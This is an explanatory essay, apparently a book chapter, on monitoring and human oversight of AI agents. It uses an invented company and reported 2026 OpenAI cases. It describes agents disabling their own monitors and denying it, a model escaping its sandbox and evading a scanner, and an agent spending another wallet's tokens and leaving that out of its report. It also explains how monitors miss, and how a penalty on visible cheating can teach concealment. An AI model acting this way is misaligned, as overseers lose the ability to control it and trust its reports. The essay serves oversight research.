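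A monitor has to keep running, whatever it reads. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened monitoring during coding jobs, and one of them denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The invented company should run its monitors where agents cannot change them, and its gateway should block inference for any agent whose monitor has stopped reporting.

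### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this approach failed with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

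In one case, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on a public website, and spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them there. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A monitor that recognised the escape attempts would have had most of an hour to raise an alert before the information became public and could not be taken back.

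In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model got past the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. It stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner. A monitor that read the whole sequence could have caught this from the text alone.

A little probability shows how evidence builds up over a sequence. Suppose one in about 10,000 of the invented company's agents is stealing data, and that each of several ordinary steps, such as opening a customer list or compressing a file, is three times as likely from a thief as from an honest agent. After one such step the odds of theft are 3 in 10,000. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, each further one multiplies the odds by three:

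| Suspicious steps | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.80% |
| 5 | 2.4% |

Using the earlier figures, where an interruption costs €2,000 and the preventable harm is €200,000, the overseer should stop the agent once the probability passes 1 per cent, at the fifth step. A monitor that judges each step alone never gets above 0.03 per cent. In practice the probability would rise more slowly than this, because real steps are seldom independent. For example, an honest agent that opens a customer list often has a reason to compress it too.

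OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

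That judgement is open to question. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it hadn't timed out. The damage was low because of luck, and a severity rating should reflect what an action would normally have done. The commentator thezvi objects more broadly in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI would reply that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which is why it pairs testing with limited, monitored use. Both can be right, because monitoring makes it safer to find new problems but doesn't show that the model has stopped producing them.

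### OpenAI's four layers

After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI extended monitoring to far more of its work, and on 29 October 2026 it described the resulting system. Accounts by NDTV Profit and in Diario TI's *OpenAI* agree on its structure:

1. **Probes.** Lightweight classifiers examine the model's activations. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms. A random 5 per cent of the activity they pass also goes on to the next layer.
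2. **AI review.** A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. **Investigation.** If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation to check what happened. Security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, and alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.
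4. **Outside evidence.** For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system data and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to AI review for its most advanced training runs and for its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The review happens at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a review at least every 30 minutes, which is safer because an agent that never finishes its turn could otherwise postpone the review.

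Older versions of the system had such gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the version in use until 21 July. Diario TI reports that they found about 10 per cent of the Codex activity OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

#### Paging people

High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Combined with the other figures, this gives a rough maximum response time for work that isn't paused automatically. An action may wait up to 30 minutes for review, the alert may take up to 15 minutes to arrive, staff may take up to 30 minutes to judge it, and the stop takes up to 35 seconds. The total is about 76 minutes, during which one of the invented company's agents would take about 52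 actions. That response would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face case but too slow in the case of the stolen customer records.

Those 15 minutes also depend on paging being switched on. According to Diario TI, false alarms keep OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Other alerts page people during working hours, and paging is off for employees' use of Codex. If the invented company paged its overseer only from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, an alert just after 18:00 on a Friday would wait 63 hours, while the agent took another 2,625 actions. An automatic pause is the obvious remedy for nights and weekends, since a wrongful pause does little harm when few people are waiting for the work.

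Customers get less from OpenAI's monitoring than its own staff do. The version for outside use of its most capable models can pause a conversation but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A company that rents its model therefore can't assume the provider's staff are watching its agents.

#### What monitoring costs

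In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between kinds of work. If the invented company spent €10,000 a day on inference, similar monitoring would cost it €2,000 a day.

Probes run before AI review because they avoid most of its cost. If reviewing an action costs half as much as the inference behind it, reviewing every action would add 50 per cent to the bill. If probes flag 5 per cent of actions and the random check adds 5 per cent of the rest, the reviewer reads 9.75 per cent of actions, which adds just under 5 per cent. This approach depends on accurate probes, because the reviewer never sees most of what they miss.

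### Ten harmful actions in a million

False alarms limit OpenAI's paging because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of the invented company's 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It raises an average of 9.5 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is true, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9 per cent of actions correctly.

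The general formula is

P(harmful | alert) = db / (db + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Here b is 0.00001, so f dominates the result. Raising d from 95 to 99 per cent would catch one more harmful action every two or three days. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would remove about 900 false alerts every day.

A reviewer that looks only at the flagged actions can do much of that work. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones.

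| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the reviewer | About 9 | About 10 | 47% |

An overseer can investigate 19 alerts a day, but hardly 1,000. In cutting the number to 19, the reviewer wrongly dismisses one true alert every two days on average.

These figures hold only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, which is unlikely if both read the same transcript and use similar models. If the reviewer kept half of the false alerts instead of 1 per cent, the overseer would face about 500 of them, and fewer than 2 per cent of her alerts would be true. OpenAI's comparison with network logs is valuable because it adds evidence that the earlier layers did not have.

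Each extra stage also leaves less time to act. The company could pause the agent during a five-minute review and release it if the alert proves false. If an idle agent costs €20 an hour, each pause costs €1.67, and 1,000 false alerts a day cost about €1,670. That is worth paying if the agent could do serious damage in five minutes, but not if it only drafts letters.

There is little public data on how often real monitors raise alerts. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI system had analysed tens of millions of coding sessions by March 2026. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. A low count alone does not show whether agents behave well or the monitor misses a lot.

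### What a random check can find

OpenAI's random 5 per cent check is meant to distinguish those two explanations by sending a better reviewer some of the activity that the probes have cleared. When misses are rare, the check takes a long time to find them.

The invented company's monitor misses one harmful action every two days on average. A 5 per cent sample of the actions it passes contains about 50,000 actions a day and would include, on average, one in 20 of those misses. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore find one only about every 40 days, after reviewing some two million actions.

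Finding no missed actions in the sample for a while proves little. Each missed action has a 5 per cent chance of being sampled, so the chance that none of n missed actions is sampled is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent only when n reaches 59. At one missed action every two days, that takes 118 days.

The check is better at exposing a serious failure. If an update made the monitor miss half of all harmful actions, or five a day, the company would very probably find a missed action within 12 days, but 59 harmful actions would have gone through by then. A larger or better-chosen sample would lower that number. For example, the company could review every payment and every bulk export of customer records, and sample routine file edits at random.

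### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI ran the new system on the agents' recorded behaviour to see whether it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

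The result is encouraging, since the old arrangement took until 19 July, but it is weak evidence about the next incident. A system that catches only half of such incidents would pass a single replay half the time. OpenAI also knew what the recording contained. While investigating the incident in August, it had used hindsight to improve its monitor's detection of the kinds of behaviour involved. If the October system kept those improvements, the replay tested it on a case it had been tuned to catch. OpenAI has published no detection rates with the result, and no outsider has validated it.

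The replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted to a new obstacle, and they might have tried something else. Its greatest limitation is that it shows when an alert would have arrived, but not whether staff would have stopped the test in response. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

The September sandbox escape is a better test, because the monitors were working on a live training run and nobody knew the outcome. They flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If the two and a half hours OpenAI needed to stop the run are also counted from the escape, detection and the wait for a reviewer took 12 per cent of that time.

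One success in live use still doesn't give a detection rate. The public knows about this escape because the monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might never become known.

### How penalties can teach concealment

Penalising a model during training whenever a monitor detects a plan to cheat in its reasoning may not stop the cheating. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and training favours whichever earns more reward.

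Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.4, and a successful cheat earns 1. The developer cancels the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the cheats that the model describes in its reasoning, and 10 per cent of the rest.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
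| Cheating openly | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cheating silently | 1 | 0.9 |

The model gains by hiding a cheat only if the penalty is in place. Silent cheating then earns the most reward, and the developer loses the text that used to reveal the problem. Honesty would earn the most only if the monitor caught more than 60 per cent of silent cheats, and a monitor that could do that would have little need for the model's reasoning.

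In earlier research, quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI found that penalising such reasoning "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent." It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers one of its misalignment monitors, and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitors run alongside training so that training does not have to wait for each investigation, but this means an action may take effect before the monitor has finished checking it.

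If the developer leaves the reward alone, training may reward a cheat that the monitor has found. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found a similar problem in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, where agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code. Training reinforced the behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to do the same in July. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the opportunity to cheat from the task, or judge the finished work without relying on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI is working on graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping when the task is impossible.

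A company can make a similar mistake without training a model. If the invented company tries 20 sets of instructions for its agents and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alerts, those instructions may have made the agents behave better or just made their reasoning less revealing. The company should compare the sets on outside evidence, such as network logs and customers' complaints, before trusting the lower alert count.

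### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Avoiding penalties does not guarantee that reasoning stays readable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its documentation a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought. Astra scored significantly lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that Astra also has more control over what its reasoning reveals.

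In a passage in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that if later generations decline in the same way, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour with its current systems. It is studying whether it can reverse the trend, and whether monitoring activations could replace some of what the reasoning used to provide.

If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, several layers could weaken at once, because the AI reviewer and the investigator both rely on reading it. Suppose the invented company switched to a new model and the monitor's detection rate fell from 95 to 70 per cent. The monitor would miss three harmful actions a day instead of one every two days. The overseer would see nothing unusual, because nearly all alerts are false and their number would hardly change. The company should therefore measure the detection rate again whenever it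 changes its model, as it would after changing the monitor.

It can also give itself more time by lengthening T(harm). A monitor that relies on actions and logs may recognise trouble only after an agent has started to do something wrong, so T(detect) is longer and T(harm) needs to be longer too. OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models offline lengthens T(harm).

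## Keeping human judgement in the decision

Extra time before a harm helps only if the person who gets the alert uses that time to judge the case. An overseer with a reliable stop button, an accurate log and half an hour to spare may still approve whatever appears on her screen.

Engineers ran into this problem in factories and cockpits decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with an arbitrary mix of the others. Operators usually have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

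### Watching and taking over

Vigilance research going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to look for rare faults. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be checking. A classic remedy is to make operators copy readings into a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, overseers who have to type a reason for every approval may well just keep entering "looks fine".

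Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost much of his skill, and he takes over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. He also lacks context. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An overseer paged at three in the morning about an agent that has been working for two days has had no such preparation.

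Bainbridge's most troubling point is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, no person can check in real time whether each decision is correct. The overseer can only judge whether the results are generally acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to judge the results. Bainbridge called this monitoring impossible. With many agents, the overseer can check more. An overseer may be unable to repeat an agent's analysis of 500 invoices, but can still check that the supplier exists and that somebody authorised the payment.

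Bainbridge's paper is short and relies on other people's studies of industrial plants and aircraft. Agents make matters worse because, unlike a boiler, they can fluently explain what they did and why.

### Radiologists, endoscopists and exam graders

Experiments clearly show automation bias, or over-trust in a machine. In one that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82 per cent to less than half. Experience reduced the bias, but much of it remained. A more reliable system would also give radiologists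 less reason for suspicion than this one, which was wrong on 30 per cent of the last 40 images.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published more recent evidence on the loss of skill. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted a drop among people who had got used to help and then had to manage without it.

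The grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, with twelve participants in four groups, suggest how people choose what to check when they can't check everything. Some used what they knew of the AI system's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. Others concentrated on borderline answers. Participants also liked picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find serious errors. The workshops collected opinions and prototypes but did not compare how many errors each approach caught, so they are more useful for design ideas than as evidence of what works.

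People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. If a company's agents take a million actions a day, overseers can't redo all of their work.

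### Green's objection to human oversight

Despite this record, governments keep relying on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt a doubtful system on the assurance that a person will catch its mistakes, and when the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer.

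Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Experiments can show that reviewers miss errors, but his second claim, that nominal oversight legitimises bad systems, is harder to establish because it depends on what the agency would have done without that oversight. The promise of a reviewer did harm if the agency would otherwise have rejected the algorithm, but if it would have used the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches even a third of the errors is an improvement. Which of these is true probably varies between agencies.

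Researchers who work on oversight design accept much of the psychological evidence. Gaube and colleagues cite Green, agree that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and add that explaining an AI system's output does not guarantee that the overseer understands it. But they argue that many failures come from conditions an organisation can change, such as the productivity targets some employers set that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Errors that reviewers miss under such targets are weak evidence of how they would perform with enough time.

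They also separate three aims that policies often treat as one. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* requires her to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires her to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. An overseer who can't achieve synergy may still be good at handover, so evidence that people fail at one aim does not show that they fail at the others.

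This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it doesn't show that any particular arrangement works. Green's demand for evidence beforehand still applies, and Gaube and colleagues offer a suitable standard: whether oversight makes harms less likely and less severe. A private company has no public vote to hold, but it can still refuse to let agents make payments until its overseers have shown, on realistic cases, that they catch bad payments.

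### The work behind a thousand alerts

The overseers need enough time to read the alerts. The invented company's monitor raises about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 9 or 10 are true. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes about 84 hours. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 14 reviewers on duty every day, or about 20 employees working five-day weeks.

| Alerts a day | Minutes for each | Review time a day | Reviewers on duty |
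|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 5 | 84 hours | 14 |
| 1,010 | 1 | 17 hours | 3 |
| 19 | 5 | 95 minutes | 1 |

Each of the 14 reviewers would read about 72 alerts a day and find about two true ones every three days. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time, and no colleague would notice for weeks. People in this situation learn to distrust the monitor and so, in practice, to trust the agents.

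A manager under pressure to cut costs will ask for the option in the second row of the table. Suppose that reading for one minute instead of five lowers the share of true alerts that reviewers recognise from 90 to 60 per cent. The company then needs 11 fewer reviewers but lets nearly three more harmful actions through every day. This pressure is common. In a Financial Times article listed in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green mentions overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads as one reason human oversight does not always work.

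The last row assumes that an AI reviewer has first removed most of the false alerts. A person can read the remaining 19 in 95 minutes and has good reason to read each one, because nearly half are true. OpenAI's early monitor for coding agents gave people even fewer to read, about 1,000 over roughly five months, or 6 or 7 a day, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

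Even a short queue needs more than four full-time employees, because alerts can arrive at any of the week's 168 hours. With 19 alerts a day, one arrives about every 76 minutes on average, so these employees would spend most of their shifts waiting. The company can give them other work, provided that an audible alarm interrupts it and nobody expects them to keep watching the dashboard between alerts.

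### Evidence that the agent did not write

Even an alert, rested overseer can approve something harmful if her information comes from the agent. OpenAI disclosed such a case on 15 October 2026. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the company had asked a research model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The work included publishing code on a test network, which charges fees in tokens with no market value. OpenAI had given the model no tokens for the fees and no permission to spend from accounts it might find.

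The model paid from someone else's account. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens were worthless. It reported that it had completed the task and did not mention whose account it had used.

This happened on 26 June. OpenAI discovered it 91 days later, on 25 September, while reviewing earlier model activity, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*. Anyone who had relied on the model's final summary would have seen a finished job and no reason to object. The same article mentions a case OpenAI had disclosed in September, in which a model put instructions into task summaries to conceal its mistakes from users. OpenAI warns that such disclosures do not indicate how often its models misbehave.

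The money was worthless, but the omission would have looked the same with real money. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all traffic, and that the system pages security staff if it detects live internet access. That should shorten the 91 days, but it does not help an overseer whose approval screen shows only the agent's summary.

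The invented company should build that screen from other sources. Ordinary software can collect the bank's list of payments, the customer records that changed and the accounts the agent used, all from systems the agent cannot edit. The overseer reads all of this before the agent's summary. The software can also raise an alert when the bank's list includes a payment that the summary leaves out.

Somebody has to connect each outside service to the screen, and the extra evidence takes time to read. If a case takes eight minutes instead of five, the 19 alerts take just over two and a half hours. The full 1,010 alerts would need 22 reviewers instead of 14, so the company has to reduce its false alerts before it can give reviewers the extra evidence.

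Bainbridge saw a related problem in process control, where an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. An agent that runs out of money and quietly finds some elsewhere hides a fault in much the same way. The company could report every refused payment and missing permission to the overseer as a separate event, without waiting to see whether the agent finishes the job.

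### Planted cases

The company can plant bad cases to test whether its overseers still notice them. For example, it might add an alert about a fictitious agent that sends customer records to an outside address, and see whether the reviewer orders a stop. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

Bainbridge warned against keeping people attentive by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The company should therefore not tamper with its working agents, and should plant test cases only in the review queue. It should tell reviewers that tests exist, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that nobody starts a real emergency response to a test.

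Two planted cases a day take about ten minutes to review and give 60 results a month. If the team catches 54 of them, its detection rate is probably between 80 and 95 per cent. That is precise enough to show a serious decline, but not to rank individual reviewers, who would each have only a handful of results. The rate also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who spots every planted data leak might still have approved the job with the missing payment.

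### Time, practice and permission to stop

Protected time means that no manager sets a quota for cases per hour, and that the company hires enough reviewers to make this possible. The company then has to pay 14 reviewers instead of 3, though it will need fewer than 14 once there are fewer false alerts.

If someone must watch a live display, the vigilance research suggests replacing them after half an hour. But the replacement needs time to understand what is going on. If that takes 15 minutes before each stint, handovers take up a third of all paid time. Two-hour stints would cut the share to about 11 per cent, but attention would be poor for most of each stint. It is usually better to rely on alarms and have people rotate between reviewing agents and doing other work.

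Some of that other work should be tasks the agents normally do. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. If the company's reviewers spend one day in ten handling invoices and customer accounts themselves, it needs 16 reviewers instead of 14. This practice is easy to cut from a budget when the agents perform well, which is when reviewers need it most. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

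Punishing overseers for honest mistakes makes them hesitate, and it can also change how they interpret evidence. Gaube and colleagues say that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence this interpretation, so an overseer who expects trouble for a wrongful stop may sincerely read an ambiguous log as harmless. If overseers use the button more freely, they will make more wrongful stops, which cost the invented company €2,000 each. The company should count both wrongful stops and the true alerts that its reviewers dismissed, because counting only wrongful stops would teach reviewers that only those mistakes matter to the company.

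### Pausing when nobody decides

When an overseer can't decide, or never sees the alert, the default determines what happens. One such default is the 30-minute pause rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It applies when monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The activity can continue only if the safety, security and research teams "conclusively determine" that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes both this rule and OpenAI's separate target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.

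The rule is a good defence against automation bias because responders need evidence to let the work continue, but not to pause it. A tired responder who finds the logs confusing therefore knows to pause the work. Without the rule, she would probably wait for more information while the agent carried on.

The rule's weakness is that people have to carry out the pause, so the work continues if the responders are asleep or busy with another incident. If the alert about the September sandbox escape had the highest priority, the rule called for a pause within about 45 minutes of the escape, but the run went on for two and a half hours.

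A timer would close that gap by having the infrastructure pause the agent 30 minutes after the alert unless an overseer had cleared it. Bainbridge similarly thought that industrial plants should shut down automatically where shutdown is simple and cheap. She also thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable.

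An automatic pause makes understaffing visible. Suppose the invented company employs only 5 reviewers for its 1,010 daily alerts. They can clear 360, which leaves 650. If uncleared alerts expire, about six true ones are lost every day without anyone noticing. If uncleared alerts trigger a pause, hundreds of agents stop on the first day, nearly all because of false alarms. Managers would then press the reviewers to work faster, and the reviewers would soon be approving cases unread. With 19 alerts a day and someone always on duty, reviewers have time to read each alert before the timer runs out. If they miss one, one agent sits idle at €20 an hour until somebody looks at the alert.

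## Supervising a system more capable than its supervisors

An overseer with 19 alerts a day has time to read each one but may not understand it. Suppose one of the invented company's agents rewrites the program that calculates every customer's bill. The new version has 20,000 lines, and nobody on the staff could have written it. The overseer can check a few sample bills, but she can't tell whether the program has a hidden flaw.

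The company can ask a second AI system to review the code. If this reviewer is as capable as the agent, people can't check its work either. The company may then want a third system to supervise the reviewer, and a fourth to supervise the third, but the last system will always lack a supervisor.

Scalable oversight is the problem of using weaker but trusted people or models to supervise stronger systems. There are three main proposals for ending the regress in which every supervisor needs its own supervisor. The first is to concentrate on work that is easier to check than to do. The second is to build a chain in which each supervisor is only a little weaker than the system it supervises. The third is to use supervisors that do one limited job and have no goals of their own.

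### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper, applies the same idea to a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. She accepts it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 20 per cent and the checks are independent, a false claim passes all of a series of five about once in 3,125 attempts, however persuasively the model argues.

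People can also divide the checking. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks beyond any single expert. An expert who can't give the right answer can often tell that a particular answer is wrong, and the paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many such judgments. For the billing program, a tax accountant could reject a wrong tax calculation without understanding the rest of the code.

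Checking loses its advantage when the claim is that something is absent. A reviewer can prove that a billing program has a fault by finding one wrong bill, but can't rule out a hidden fault by finding a thousand correct ones.

A supervisor also needs to check thoroughly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors that could intervene at checkpoints while agents worked. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for first with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download. They wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (small units of text) per checkpoint, respectively, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000 and scored lower. Only some of the differences between models were statistically significant, but the result suggests that a company need not always buy the most capable model to supervise its agents.

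### Four games at a 400-point gap

The best-known attempt to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

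p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where H and G are the two players' ratings in that game. A player who is 400 points ahead should win 10 games out of 11.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating this rating to skill in each role, then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher.

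| Game | What Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Identify the impostor and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over to its assigned answer | Judge which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful fault in a working program | Notice the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

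Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The weaker side did not have a good chance of success in any of the four games.

The games differed in who gained more from greater ability. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose at all. More capable models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they did not hide them better. In Debate and Wargames, the Guard improved with ability while Houdini stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which the supervisor gains more from ability and also has an advantage from the start.

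The percentages deserve less weight than the comparison between games. The researchers told models to act as adversaries, and a model that role-plays an escape in a story may be unable to carry out its plan. The backdoors were often obvious to humans. Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

### How long a chain can be

In a chain, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Every link has to hold, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances that each link holds.

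The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to two invented games, assuming that skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. A supervisor beats an equally capable opponent 99 times in 100 in the favourable game and half the time in the even game.

| Links in the chain | Favourable game, total gap of 1,200 points | Even game, total gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
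| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 76% | Less than one in a million |

Splitting the gap helps a lot in the favourable game because each supervisor then faces an opponent only a little stronger than itself. After seven links, the small risks at each link add up to more than the company gains from smaller steps. In the even game, every link is more likely to fail than to hold, so a longer chain is more likely to fail. A chain can therefore help only if supervisors already have an advantage. The success rates for the four real games already assume the best number of links.

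Even a good chain of supervision has to succeed again with every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues describe how long control lasts as a half-life. If each generation brings a 10 per cent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below one half at the seventh generation. A company that replaced its model every four months would reach that point in 28 months.

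These calculations treat the links as independent. In practice, if a supervisor misses a hidden fault in a model, that model becomes the next supervisor and may overlook the same fault or pass it on.

A model trained by a weaker supervisor may not inherit all of the supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on answers from a much weaker GPT-2-level model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. But the paper also cites evidence that training on too many of the weaker model's answers can eventually wipe out the gain, presumably because the stronger model then learns the errors as well.

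### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to give the supervisor the advantage that a chain needs. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

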